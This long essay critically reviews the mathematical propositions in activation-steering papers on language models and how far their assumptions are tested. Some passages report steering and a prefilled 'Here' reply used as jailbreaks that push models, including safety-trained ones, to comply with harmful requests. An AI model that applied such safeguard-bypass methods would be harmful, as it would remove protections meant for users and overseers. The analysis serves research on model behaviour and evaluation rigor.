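The rates on Llama 3.1 8B are still striking. For refusal, they were 100% at all three layers.

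The evidence for the remedy is better. Removing the sharp part improved the generated text in all 25 conditions tested. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 78% of harmful requests without steering. A difference-of-means vector meant to increase refusals lowered that rate to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer, while the cleaned vector, with the sharp part removed, raised it to between 88% and 98%. Reversing the original vector also helped, but at one layer refusals reached only 68%, compared with 98% for the cleaned vector. In a milder test on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the cleaned vector still raised false refusals from 4% to 11%, and the original raised them to 16%.

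These results don't depend on the propositions. The propositions describe curvature at strength 1, but the text experiments used strengths of 3 and 5, where Azizi and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms may dominate.

### Activations that no prompt can produce

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* takes a different approach to the gap between activations and behaviour. Its main argument for a random steering vector v is a counting argument. Steering moves one prompt's activation exactly onto another's only if v equals the difference between them, which is a single point in a continuous space. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, so a random v has probability zero of equalling any of these differences.

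A difference-of-means vector isn't random once the model is fixed, so the proof treats the weights as random. The gap between a steered activation and another prompt's activation is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. The proof then constructs weights for which the gap isn't zero, which means the gap is nonzero with probability 1. This step uses more than algebra and definitions, so it gets a mark in the four-step check.

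The proof assumes exact arithmetic, real-analytic activation functions, and weights that start from a continuous random distribution and undergo finitely many training steps. It also assumes that the prompts used to compute the vector don't all share a token at any position. That last assumption is false for chat models as people normally run them, because every prompt starts with the same special token. The construction seems to need less, so the assumption could probably be weakened.

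The assumption of exact arithmetic is harder to drop. An activation made of 4,096 16-bit numbers has at most 2^65,536 possible values, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows more 4,000-token prompts than that. Counting therefore can't show that there are activations no prompt can produce on a real computer. The paper leaves rounding to future work, as well as how close steered activations come to natural ones.

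The theorem also applies to a steering vector too short to change any word of the output. In that case, no prompt produces the steered activation, but the original prompt produces the same text without steering. The theorem therefore doesn't show that steering can produce text that prompting can't.

The paper's experiments show that a prompt can make a model behave more like its steered version without bringing its activations closer to the steered ones. A token-by-token search for prompts that match the steered activations failed in three small models. The nearest match was usually the original prompt, which produced unsteered replies. After seeing up to 64 examples of harmful answers, Llama 3.2 1B began to comply with harmful requests, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. Making Llama 3 8B begin its reply with "Here" raised compliance from 4% to 93%, compared with 99%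 for steering. A version with extra safety training never complied after "Here" but complied 91% of the time under steering.

The paper concludes that steering a model into a behaviour doesn't imply that someone could get the same behaviour with a prompt. The version of the model with extra safety training supports this, at least for the one attack tested. The theorem adds little support, because it holds whether or not a model is easy to jailbreak.

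### The claim that steering vectors are not identifiable

Critics of steering also publish theorems, and these deserve the same checks. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't reveal which direction represents a concept, because infinitely many vectors have the same effect. The proof takes a vector v₀ in the null space of J, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

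J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ has the same effect as v in the linear approximation. Conversely, if two vectors have the same effect, their difference is in the null space. "Different vectors have the same effect" and "J has a non-zero null space" are therefore the same statement.

The three numbered assumptions require only that J has rank at least 1, so they don't guarantee a nonzero vector in its null space. J has far more rows than columns, because the vocabulary has many more entries than the activation has dimensions, so it can have full rank and a null space containing only zero. The proof needs directions that have exactly zero effect, but Venkatesh and Kurapath appeal to J's "effective rank", which ignores small singular values even though the corresponding directions still have a small effect.

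The proof also establishes much less than the definition requires. Two vectors count as equivalent only if they give identical outputs for every prompt and every strength, but the proof uses a linear approximation at one prompt. The earlier example, where the remaining layers only normalise, shows the difference if both coordinates are now outputs. At h = (3, 4), J sends h to zero, because lengthening an activation doesn't change its direction. By the proof, v = (1, 0) and v′ = v + h = (4, 4) are therefore equivalent.

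| Activation | Strength | Output with v | Output with v′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.1 | (0.613, 0.790) | (0.611, 0.791) |
| (3, 4) | 1 | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.659, 0.753) |
| (4, −3) | 1 | (0.857, −0.514) | (0.992, 0.124) |

The two vectors nearly match at low strength on the first prompt. They differ at higher strength, and on the second prompt one of the outputs has the opposite sign.

For the equivalence to hold on all prompts, even in the linear approximation, v₀ must lie in the null space of every prompt's J. An appendix acknowledges this and argues that the null spaces coincide because all prompts use the same few output dimensions, but this is a further assumption. If each J had rank 59, the effective rank reported for the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and the prompts used unrelated dimensions, 70 prompts would be enough to eliminate any shared null space. The correlated Jacobians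 found by Skifstad and colleagues make some overlap plausible, but correlated matrices can have different null spaces.

Venkatesh and Kurapath computed the figure of 59 from the covariance of activations on 200 prompts, so it doesn't come from J either. The covariance shows where activations vary, not how later layers respond. With 200 prompts, its rank is at most 199 in any model, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would look "null" by default. (The fractions they print, such as 94.1% for this layer, fit a denominator of 1,000 instead of 4,096.) They say they haven't verified the link to the null space of J. In one condition, Azizi and colleagues compared the directions in which activations vary most with the sharp directions, and found no more overlap than between random subspaces.

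### Orthogonal vectors and their length

In the main experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random vector orthogonal to v and checked whether steering still worked. But a vector orthogonal to v need not be in the null space of J. For example, if J is the single row (0.5, 1) and v = (1, 0), the orthogonal vector (0, 1) has twice the effect of v.

The main text describes the added vectors as having length one, while v is a difference of means whose length depends on the data. If v had length 10, adding an orthogonal vector of length one would turn it by less than 6 degrees, which should change little. The effect sizes are therefore hard to interpret without the length of v.

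They report Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, and treat anything below 0.2 as negligible.

| Comparison | Size of d |
|---|---|
| v with and without an orthogonal vector, 10 vectors per trait | 0.06 to 0.19 |
| The same, 50 vectors per trait | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| The same, in a test with three sets of prompts | up to about 0.7 |
| Difference of means and first principal component | 0.01 to 0.25 |

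With 100 prompts per condition, two independent sets of scores with no real difference would give an average absolute d of about 0.11, so most of the values in the first row are close to what chance would produce. The values near 0.7, for truthfulness and agreeableness on the same kind of prompt used to build the vectors, are much larger than that. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute them to higher variance in the classifiers that scored the text, but higher variance should make d smaller, because d is divided by the spread of the scores.

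An appendix tests this more directly. It uses an orthogonal vector as long as v and measures the distance between the two lists of next-token scores, which would be close to zero if the orthogonal vector were in the null space. This distance was 85% to 105% of the distance that v itself moved the scores in Qwen 2.5 3B, and 54% to 84% in Llama, so the orthogonal vectors clearly affect the output of the later layers.

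The appendix draws the opposite conclusion, because the orthogonal vector changes the scores less than replacing v with a random vector of equal length does. The ratio of the two distances was about 0.7 in Qwen. But replacing v shifts the activation by the difference between two vectors, and the difference between orthogonal vectors of equal length is √2 times as long as either. The ratio would therefore be 1/√2, or about 0.71, even if later layers responded equally to all directions.

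The comparison between extraction methods is more relevant, because neither vector is a small change to the other. The difference of means and the first principal component had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the scores differed little. The sign of the cosine is uninformative on its own, since a principal component can point either way. The scores would also differ little if both vectors had very little effect, and the paper gives no effect size for how far each vector moved the scores from their unsteered level.

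Other evidence still supports the paper's broader conclusion that successful steering doesn't identify a concept's one true direction. Braun and colleagues found nearly orthogonal vectors that steered the same behaviour about equally well. A simple argument also supports the conclusion without requiring J to have a null space. In the linear approximation, measuring one trait on 100 prompts gives at most 100 equations for the 4,096 entries of v. This leaves at least 3,996 dimensions free, even if the full list of scores would determine v completely.

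To test the stronger claim, an experimenter could compute J on many prompts and find the directions with the smallest effect across all of them. If the claim is right, the scores should barely change when the experimenter adds one of these directions on new prompts, at the full length of v and at the strengths people use.

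## Turning an exact guarantee into one that can be tested

Suppose a paper claims that adding αv leaves another behaviour unchanged because the two directions are orthogonal. The exact decomposition proves this for any model, so no measurement could refute it. The author can usually repair such a proposition by allowing the assumption to be slightly wrong and calculating how much the error could change the other behaviour. The resulting guarantee is weaker, but it includes quantities that someone can measure and that may turn out to be too large.

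### A bound on off-target effects

Let g be a score that steering should leave alone, such as the log-odds of refusing against complying at the next token. It is a function of the activation h at the steered layer, so it includes everything the later layers do. Let v have length one, and define:

- G, the length of the gradient of g at h
- ε, the cosine between that gradient and v, ignoring its sign
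- L, the largest size of the second derivative of g along v, anywhere between h and h + αv

By Taylor's theorem, the change in g is α(∇g·v) plus a remainder of at most ½Lα². The first term has size αGε, so

|change in g| ≤ αGε + ½Lα²

The exact proposition is the special case where ε and L are both zero. The table uses G = 1, ε = 0.05 and L = 0.02.

| Strength α | Overlap term αGε | Curvature term ½Lα² | Bound |
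|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.04 |

If g is a log-odds, a change of 0.36 multiplies the odds by at most 1.4, and a change of 1.04 by at most 2.8. The curvature term makes up most of the bound once α exceeds 2Gε/L, which is 5 here. Making v perfectly orthogonal to the gradient would therefore lower the bound at strength 8 only from 1.04 to 0.64.

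The bound uses the cosine between the steering vector and the gradient of g, which can differ greatly from the cosine between two concept directions. Suppose again that the later layers only rescale the activation to length one, and let g be the second coordinate afterwards. At (3, 4), the steering vector (1, 0) is orthogonal to the concept's axis, but the gradient of g is (−0.096, 0.072), so ε is 0.8. At strength 2, g falls by 0.175, and the bound is 0.217. The second derivative rises from 0.0026 at h to about 0.0127 near the end of the steering step, so measuring it only at h would make L about five times too small.

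### Measuring the terms

One backward pass through the later layers gives ∇g for a prompt, and the absolute value of its dot product with v is Gε. The second-derivative formula from the previous section gives an estimate of L when it is centred on several points between h and h + αv instead of on h alone. The largest value found may be below the true maximum, so it needs a safety margin. If the method adds v to every token, h and v must cover all the tokens together. A unit vector repeated over 100 tokens has length 10, so a strength of 4 per token counts as 40 in the formula.

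The inequality follows from calculus and holds even for a random v, so only the values of Gε and L are empirical. The author should choose these values on one set of prompts and test the bound on another. If g changes by more than the bound on any new prompt, at least one of the values was too small. If none of 59 randomly drawn prompts breaks the bound, the author can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such prompts would.

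A bound can also be correct but useless. The author should decide in advance how large a change is acceptable, because this determines the highest usable strength. With the numbers above, a limit of 0.5 allows strengths up to 5. If the method needs a strength of 8 to change its target behaviour, the bound doesn't guarantee an acceptable change at the strength people would use. The bound would also be of little use if next-token scores stayed within it while whole replies changed noticeably.

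The repaired proposition has a stated error term and measurable premises. It also implies that curvature can matter more than overlap, which is hard to guess from the assumptions. It has known failure cases, such as ReLU networks, whose slope changes suddenly and which therefore may have no finite L. These four features are also useful for judging published theorems.

### Erasing a concept from linear readers

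*LEACE* (2023) proves a theorem about removing a concept whose conclusion is much stronger than its assumptions. For activations from two classes, such as formal and informal text, it proves that the classes have the same mean activation if and only if no linear classifier can beat the best constant predictor under any convex loss. A constant predictor gives the same answer for every activation.

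If the two classes have the same mean, a linear classifier has the same average output on both, because its average output over a class equals its output at the class mean. With a convex loss, replacing every output in a class by the class average can't increase the loss, so a constant prediction does at least as well as the classifier. For the converse, suppose a constant predictor is optimal under the usual cross-entropy loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the classifier's weights must then be zero. This derivative is proportional to the difference between the class means, so the means must be equal.

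A claim about infinitely many classifiers thus reduces to comparing two vectors. *LEACE* also derives the smallest affine edit that makes the means equal. For two classes, the formula simplifies to

h becomes h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

where δ is the difference of means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance of the activations. The edit moves h along δ, but it decides how far by reading h along Σ⁻¹δ. For example, let Σ = diag(4, 1), δ = (1, 1) and μ = 0. The average squared length of the edit is 1.6, compared with 2.5 for projecting out δ in the ordinary way.

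If the activations have equal variance in every direction, the edit reduces to the ablation that Gaintseva and colleagues proved optimal, but the theorem doesn't require equal variance. The same edit is also the smallest under every inner product, whereas in the earlier example of a tilted boundary, the shortest route depended on how one measured distance.

"Smallest" still refers to distance, not damage. In one experiment, researchers removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. The table shows the resulting prediction loss in bits per byte.

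| Model | No edit | Random subspace removed | Parts of speech removed | Predicting from token frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Removing random subspaces with the same number of dimensions did almost no harm, so the number removed doesn't explain the effect. But the edited Pythia models did worse than a predictor that ignores context, which shouldn't happen from losing only part-of-speech information.

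The guarantee covers only linear readers, and a language model's later layers are nonlinear. As in the earlier example with the absolute value, a nonlinear reader can perfectly separate two classes even when their means are equal. *LEACE* conjectures that protecting a concept from every nonlinear reader without destroying other information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

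He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found a limit that applies even to linear readers. They studied image models, including ones for chest X-rays, where a hospital might want to share activations that reveal a collapsed lung but not whether the patient has a chest tube. Suppose that, within each diagnosis, patients with and without a tube have the same mean activation. Let m₁ and m₀ be the means with and without a collapsed lung, and let β be the difference in the rate of collapsed lungs between patients with a tube and patients without one. The overall difference of means between the tube groups is then

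β(m₁ − m₀)

Erasing the tube from the whole population requires this to be zero. If tubes and collapsed lungs are associated, β isn't zero, so m₁ must equal m₀, and then no linear reader can detect a collapsed lung. An edit that keeps the diagnosis linearly readable can therefore hide the tube in the whole population or within each diagnosis, but not both.

This proof is short but not trivial, because it predicts something that a standard check would miss. After global erasure, He and colleagues could still detect the hidden attribute within groups in all four general image models they tested, using 85 pairs of facial attributes. The gap between the overall and within-group tests grew with the strength of the association. They also point out that a fully trained linear classifier must score at chance on the data used to fit the eraser. Researchers who report that result have checked their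 code but still need to test new data.

The same distinction may explain a result in *LEACE*. Removing gender from representations of short biographies reduced the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession, from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited representations raised the gap to 0.158. The theorem guarantees that men and women have equal average representations over all biographies, but these averages can still differ within a profession.

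### Alignment gains and lost helpfulness

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, try to prove a result about the answers themselves. They define alignment, B, as the probability of an aligned answer minus that of a misaligned one, and helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. Their main conclusion is that alignment grows linearly with steering strength while helpfulness falls quadratically, so weak steering can improve alignment with little loss of helpfulness.

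The alignment theorem, as its proof derives it, is

B ≥ tanh(½Δλα + arctanh B₀)

where B₀ is the alignment without steering. The product λα is how far steering moves the final activation, and Δ is the least advantage that a unit of this movement gives any aligned answer over any misaligned one. (The main text omits the ½.) Assuming that Δ is positive means assuming that steering favours every aligned answer over every misaligned one. The theorem converts this assumption into probabilities, so the guarantee that strong enough steering produces aligned answers is close to a restatement.

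The test of this premise is also weak. Wolf and colleagues found that the gap between "good" and "bad" answer tokens grew with steering strength. But they took the good tokens from the 40 most probable with steering and the bad tokens from the 40 most probable without it. Any vector that changes the output, including a random one, tends to raise the good tokens relative to the bad ones under this definition. They also measured the average gap, whereas the theorem depends on the smallest.

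The helpfulness theorem has more content. It assumes that steering adds random noise to the scores of the most probable answers when the question has nothing to do with the steered behaviour. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.8 and two equally likely wrong answers share the rest. Steering raises the score of one wrong answer by s and lowers the other by s. Their combined weight is then multiplied by (eˢ + e⁻ˢ)/2, which is about 1 + s²/2 when s is small. The first-order effects cancel, and the correct answer's probability becomes:

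| Change in scores s | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 0.780 |
| 1 | 0.722 |
| 2 | 0.515 |

Doubling s from 0.5 to 1 makes the loss about four times as large. This isn't obvious from the assumption, and it could easily be false of a real model. If steering systematically favoured wrong answers, the loss would at first grow in proportion to s.

However, the theorem gives only an *upper* limit on helpfulness. Strong steering must therefore reduce helpfulness, but gentle steering might also do harm, since actual helpfulness could fall much faster than the limit. The claim that gentle steering changes behaviour more than it reduces helpfulness therefore depends on the experiments. In Llama 2 13B and its chat version, a strength of 2.5 reversed the behaviour, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only moderately.

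Wolf and colleagues also estimated the constants in two ways, which more authors should do. Direct measurement put the constant that controls the loss of helpfulness between 0.1 and 0.4, and fitting the curves gave 0.33 to 0.66. For Δλ, direct measurement gave 0.1 to 0.4 and fitting gave 0.5 to 3, which don't overlap. They attribute this to measuring the gap over a wider range of strengths than the one where behaviour changed most. If they fitted the formula without the ½, adding it would double the fitted values and widen the discrepancy.

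### Predictions about stronger steering

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves its theorem on rising and falling token probabilities in a highly simplified setting. It assumes that each concept is a separate set of tokens, each context contains tokens from only one concept, and the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly. The paper acknowledges that real contexts and concepts aren't like this.

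Two further predictions follow. The total probability of the target concept should rise along an S-shaped curve, and the model's average prediction loss should increase by about

½α² × (average variance of M)

for small α, where M(z) is again the rate at which steering raises the score of token z. There is no term proportional to α because a perfect predictor can't improve, so its loss is lowest without steering. The paper's conclusion that steering necessarily harms overall performance is thus the assumption of perfect training in another form. The coefficient is new information, though, and an author could check it by computing the variance of M on real prompts.

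The experiments covered eleven models and twelve concepts. In every model, the loss on a million tokens of web text formed a U shape around zero. This is a fair test of the shape, since a real model's loss could have been lowest somewhere else, but the main experiments don't test the coefficient. The probability of the concept, as judged by another language model, mostly followed an S-shaped curve, with exceptions that included cases where punctuation became the most likely output. The theory also predicts that the tokens with the highest M dominate at high strength. This was true for steering at the final layer but generally not at intermediate layers, where most people steer.

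Another result in the paper needs none of the simplifying assumptions. Because the later components normalise their input, what they add to the activation stays bounded however large α becomes, so at very high strength the steering vector v outweighs everything else. The scores therefore approach those produced by v alone, whatever the prompt. Researchers can calculate this limit before steering anything. In the experiments, the loss levelled off at high strength, which also shows that a bound with a ½Lα² term is far too pessimistic there.

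### Steering combined with examples in the prompt

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, predict how steering interacts with prompting. They treat the model as weighing two hypotheses, that it should show a behaviour or that it shouldn't. Examples in the prompt count as evidence, and steering changes the starting odds. With N examples and steering strength α, the log-odds of the behaviour are

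b + aα + γNᵏ

where b, a, γ and k are constants fitted to the data. The exponent k is below 1 because each new example adds less than the last. The behaviour becomes more likely than not when this sum passes zero. For instance, with b = −4, a = γ = 1 and k = 0.5, it takes 16 examples without steering, 9 at strength 1 and 4 at strength 2.

The derivation assumes that concept directions are nearly orthogonal, but the prediction doesn't depend on that assumption. If the log-odds are linear in h, steering changes them in proportion to α even when concept directions overlap. The constant a is fitted, so it includes the effect of any overlap. The model's success is therefore evidence that the log-odds are linear, but not that the directions are nearly orthogonal.

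Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas, such as psychopathy and moral nihilism, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. The table shows correlations between the formula's predictions and the model's behaviour at steering strengths not used to fit the formula.

| Model | Probability of the behaviour | Number of examples at the crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
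| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

For behaviours that the model already tended to show, the correlation for probability was lower, at 0.87. These are good results for a formula with four constants, but many of the strengths were only 0.1 apart, so most left-out values had close neighbours in the data and almost any smooth curve would have predicted them well. A harder test would fit the constants at two strengths and predict all the others. It should also compare the formula with one in which the effect of steering depends on N, since additivity is the distinctive claim.

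The paper reports that in Llama 3.1 8B the formula works only for steering strengths up to about 3 for some personas and 1.5 for others, and that beyond some point the answers approach a coin toss. It also reports that steering had no clear effect on at least one other model, phi-4-mini-instruct. The formula describes averages over many prompts, so it is compatible with the finding that steering moves many individual inputs the wrong way.

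### Minimising damage to other features

The method in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* handles imperfect orthogonality directly. Let d be the target direction, and let Δ be the change that steering makes to an activation of length one. The damage to another feature with unit direction f is (f·Δ)². Suppose every other feature overlaps with d by at most ε. Split Δ into a part of length c along d and a part of length p orthogonal to it. As long as ε is small, the largest possible value of |f·Δ| is

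εc + √(1 − ε²) p

The method fixes how far the activation must reach along d, so c is the same for every permitted edit. For any small ε, the best edit is therefore the one with the smallest p, which is a plain rotation towards d. Relaxing orthogonality increases the damage but doesn't change which edit is best. Anyone who has proved an optimality result for exactly orthogonal features should check whether it still holds when the features are only nearly orthogonal.

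For features that cluster in some directions, the paper replaces the worst case with an average and estimates the weights from ordinary activations. The theory then predicts that the weighted method will do less damage than plain rotation. The table compares the two methods, averaged over steering strengths, for steering that aimed to make models comply with harmful requests.

| Model | Compliance, rotation | Compliance, weighted | Benchmark accuracy, rotation | Benchmark accuracy, weighted |
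|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

The differences are small and mixed. The paper suggests that its optimiser sometimes took overly large steps. That may be true, but the predicted advantage has hardly appeared. The weighted method did beat ordinary addition by up to 20 percentage points of accuracy at equal compliance, but most of that gain probably doesn't come from the weighting, since plain rotation performs almost as well.

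The paper also reports a correlation stronger than −0.9 between its damage measure and benchmark accuracy in Qwen 2.5 14B. Each point is a method at a particular strength, and stronger steering increases the damage measure while lowering accuracy. The unweighted distance might correlate with accuracy just as well, so a useful test would compare the two correlations. Using a model that steering affects more would also help, because Qwen complied with only about 7% of the harmful requests.

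### An exact probe and a finite error

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* proves that a physical quantity never falls as steering gets stronger, provided that a linear probe of the representation predicts the quantity exactly. The paper calls exact prediction an "idealized limit" and leaves the effect of a finite probe error to future work. This is a good way to present the assumption because it tells the reader what is missing. The proof also shows how to work out the effect of probe error.

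Let ψ(u) be the quantity that results from a sequence of robot actions u, and let p(u) be the probe's prediction. In the paper's model, steering multiplies the probability of each action sequence by e^(αp(u)) and rescales the total to 1. Differentiating the average of ψ with respect to α gives

slope = Cov(ψ, p)

With an exact probe, p equals ψ and the slope is the variance of ψ, which can't be negative. This is the theorem. Now suppose the probe has an error e = ψ − p. Let S be the standard deviation of p over the action sequences that the robot might choose, and let E be the standard deviation of e. Then

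slope = Var(p) + Cov(e, p) ≥ S(S − E)

so the quantity keeps rising as long as E is smaller than S. If S is 3 cm and E is 1 cm, the slope is at least 6, compared with 9 if the same predictions had no error.

This version also shows that the guarantee may not hold under strong steering. Strong steering concentrates the probability on a few action sequences with similar predictions, so S shrinks while E may not. Suppose only two sequences remain, with predictions of 10 cm and 9 cm but true results of 8 cm and 11 cm. More steering then favours the first sequence and lowers the true average.

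The paper first checks its theorem on a simulated system built so that the probe is exact. The slope matched the variance to about eleven decimal places. This confirms the algebra and the code, but the experiment couldn't test the assumption that the probe is exact.

The next test used OpenVLA-OFT, a trained robot-control model. On new episodes, the probe explained 90% to 98% of the variance in how an action sequence would move two mugs, so its error was at most about a third of the spread in the results. This is encouraging, but the result pools many states, while the condition on E and S applies to the actions available in one state. OpenVLA-OFT also outputs a single action sequence instead of a distribution, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

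For this reason, the researchers calculated a new steering direction in each state by tracing the probe's prediction back through the part of the model that produces actions. The quantity rose steadily with steering strength in 138 of 140 states. The table shows the median effect, in millimetres, of raising the strength from −8 to 8 for this direction and for two that ignore how the model produces actions.

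| Quantity to increase | Traced through the action component | Direction of the action-dependent probe | Direction that reads the current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the gripper | 9.8 | 0.4 | −4.2 |
| Height of the white mug | 12.9 | 2.1 | −2.2 |
| Closeness of the white mug to the plate | 11.9 | 7.6 | −11.3 |

Steering along the direction that reads the current value moved all three quantities the wrong way, even though that direction predicted the mugs' current positions well. A proposition that justifies steering along a probe's direction by the probe's accuracy would have failed here.

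## Deciding how much weight a proposition deserves in a review

A reviewer who finds that a proposition adds little to its assumptions still has to decide how much that should affect the review, because the proof may be correct and the paper may also contain a useful method and fair experiments. Conference instructions give limited help, since they focus on whether results are correct and complete.

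### What conferences ask reviewers to check

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the main machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist for each paper, stating whether every theoretical result has "the full set of assumptions and a complete (and correct) proof" and confirming that the abstract matches the results. ICML reviewers rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and soundness includes whether proofs are correct and "based on reasonable assumptions". ICLR reviewers must judge whether the paper supports its claims and whether its results are correct and rigorous.

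The earlier proposition about orthogonal vectors v₁, …, vₖ can meet all of these requirements. It states both its assumptions, its proof is complete, and an abstract that claims no interference "for orthogonal concepts" would match the result. Its assumptions can also count as "reasonable". Under the NeurIPS guidelines for theory papers, reviewers weigh assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the literature, and orthogonality is a common assumption in steering research. The same guidelines say that a theory paper needs no experiments. That is sensible for a new proof technique, but a theorem about how steering affects real models is of little use until someone tests its assumptions on one.

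Some of the conference instructions help. In its checklist, NeurIPS encourages authors to point out strong assumptions and explain how robust their results are to violations. An honest "no" is not normally grounds for rejection, but it gives the reviewer something to ask about. ICML tells reviewers to assess soundness separately from impact, so a trivial guarantee can score 4 for soundness and 1 for significance. NeurIPS also gives an example of a result that is rigorous, clear and important but not original: "A linear classifier cannot separate a nonlinear decision boundary". Readers already know it or wouldn't be surprised by it. The example comes from the rules for negative results, but the reasoning applies equally to positive ones.

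ICLR publishes a sample review that shows how to question an assumption. The paper under review claimed to go beyond earlier work restricted to tables of values. The reviewer noticed that a theorem seemed to hold only if the model could express the correct values exactly, which can be nearly as limiting as using tables. The reviewer pointed to the line of the appendix that uses the assumption and offered to raise the score if the theory and experiments were clarified.

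### Whether equations impress readers

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested whether irrelevant mathematics makes research look better. The participants were 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees, recruited online. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence containing an equation. The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols matched nothing in the abstract.

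| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |
| All | 200 | 4.7 points |

The overall effect is statistically significant but small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most machine-learning reviewers fall in the first row, where the 95% confidence interval is about −6 to 3 points, so a large effect in that group is unlikely. However, people with mathematical training can easily see that Eriksson's equation is out of place, whereas a trivial guarantee is harder to dismiss because it is correct and on topic. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how journalists or policymakers might read a steering paper than about how reviewers do.

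The evidence on how mathematics sways reviewers comes mostly from personal accounts. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) use "mathiness" for mathematics that "obfuscates or impresses rather than clarifies". Lipton recalls an experienced researcher advising that a paper needed more equations because they tend to convince reviewers of technical depth. One form of mathiness is the spurious theorem, which lends authority to experiments without supporting the paper's main claims, and Steinhardt admits to having published one.

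The paper that introduced Adam, a method for training neural networks, included a convergence theorem for convex problems, although it focused mainly on non-convex ones. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. People kept training networks with Adam anyway, which suggests that the theorem was never their reason for using it. A reviewer can apply the same test in advance by supposing that a paper's theorem is false and asking who would do anything differently.

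Lipton and Steinhardt give examples rather than counts, so their paper doesn't establish how common spurious theorems are. They also say their account of the causes, including a shortage of experienced reviewers, is speculative.

### What simple propositions are good for

A short proposition can still be worth printing because it can define a method precisely enough for others to implement. Ogasawara and colleagues define their change of coordinates this way, but they don't define their "orthogonal" variant, so readers can't tell which edit they ran. A proposition can also make a premise explicit. *Genesis Steering* states its eigenvector assumption, so readers can see how much of the conclusion was already contained in it. Finally, a proposition about an idealised case can help find bugs, because code that fails to reproduce an exact result has one.

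Idealisation is normal in science. The textbook formula for a pendulum's period assumes tiny swings, and physicists use it because they know the error, which is under 1% for a swing of 20 degrees to each side. It would be unfair to hold a steering paper to a stricter standard, but few steering papers report the error introduced by assuming orthogonality, and without that figure a reader can't tell whether the assumption is harmless.

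Lipton and Steinhardt also take seriously the worry that high standards delay original ideas. They would rather see an idea published in a paper that breaks the guidelines than not shared at all. Rejecting a good method because its theorem is dull is a worse mistake than including the theorem.

The objection to trivial guarantees is mostly about how papers describe them. "Provably" applies to a conditional statement, but abstracts usually omit the condition, so the word seems to describe the method. "Theoretically grounded" has the same problem. Im and Li write that their findings "validate our theoretical insights", although no experiment could have contradicted their least-squares theorem. An author can fix the wording by stating the condition in a few words, as in "provably, if the concepts are orthogonal".

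### When proofs cost almost nothing

AI systems can now prove a short matrix identity in moments, so a correct proposition is weaker evidence that its authors understand their method. Suppose 80% of papers with theoretical insight used to include a correct proposition, compared with 20% of other papers. Finding one would have multiplied the odds of insight by 4. If AI raises the 20% to 75%, finding one multiplies the odds by only about 1.07.

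When proofs are easy to produce, an author can also work backwards from the desired result. They can look for assumptions under which a method beats its rivals, try a dozen sets and publish the most natural-looking one. The proof is valid, but the reader never sees the eleven sets that failed. This is like running many statistical tests and reporting the best result, but conferences have no equivalent of a correction for multiple tests.

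On the other hand, effort was never a good reason to believe a theorem, and it isn't among the review criteria above. One-line guarantees were easy to produce long before AI, so their value as evidence has changed less than that of long proofs. AI should also make it easier to prove better propositions. ICML 2026 scheduled two weeks for discussion between authors and reviewers. An author with a capable AI system could use that time to add an error term for imperfect orthogonality, so a reviewer can reasonably ask for one.

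The conferences hold authors responsible for their papers, whatever tools they use. ICML lets reviewers report low-quality AI-generated content as possible misconduct, and ICLR requires authors to disclose significant use of language models. But a reviewer can rarely tell whether a person or a model wrote a ten-line proof, and doesn't need to, because the premises need the same tests either way.

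### A worked example: steering in a larger space

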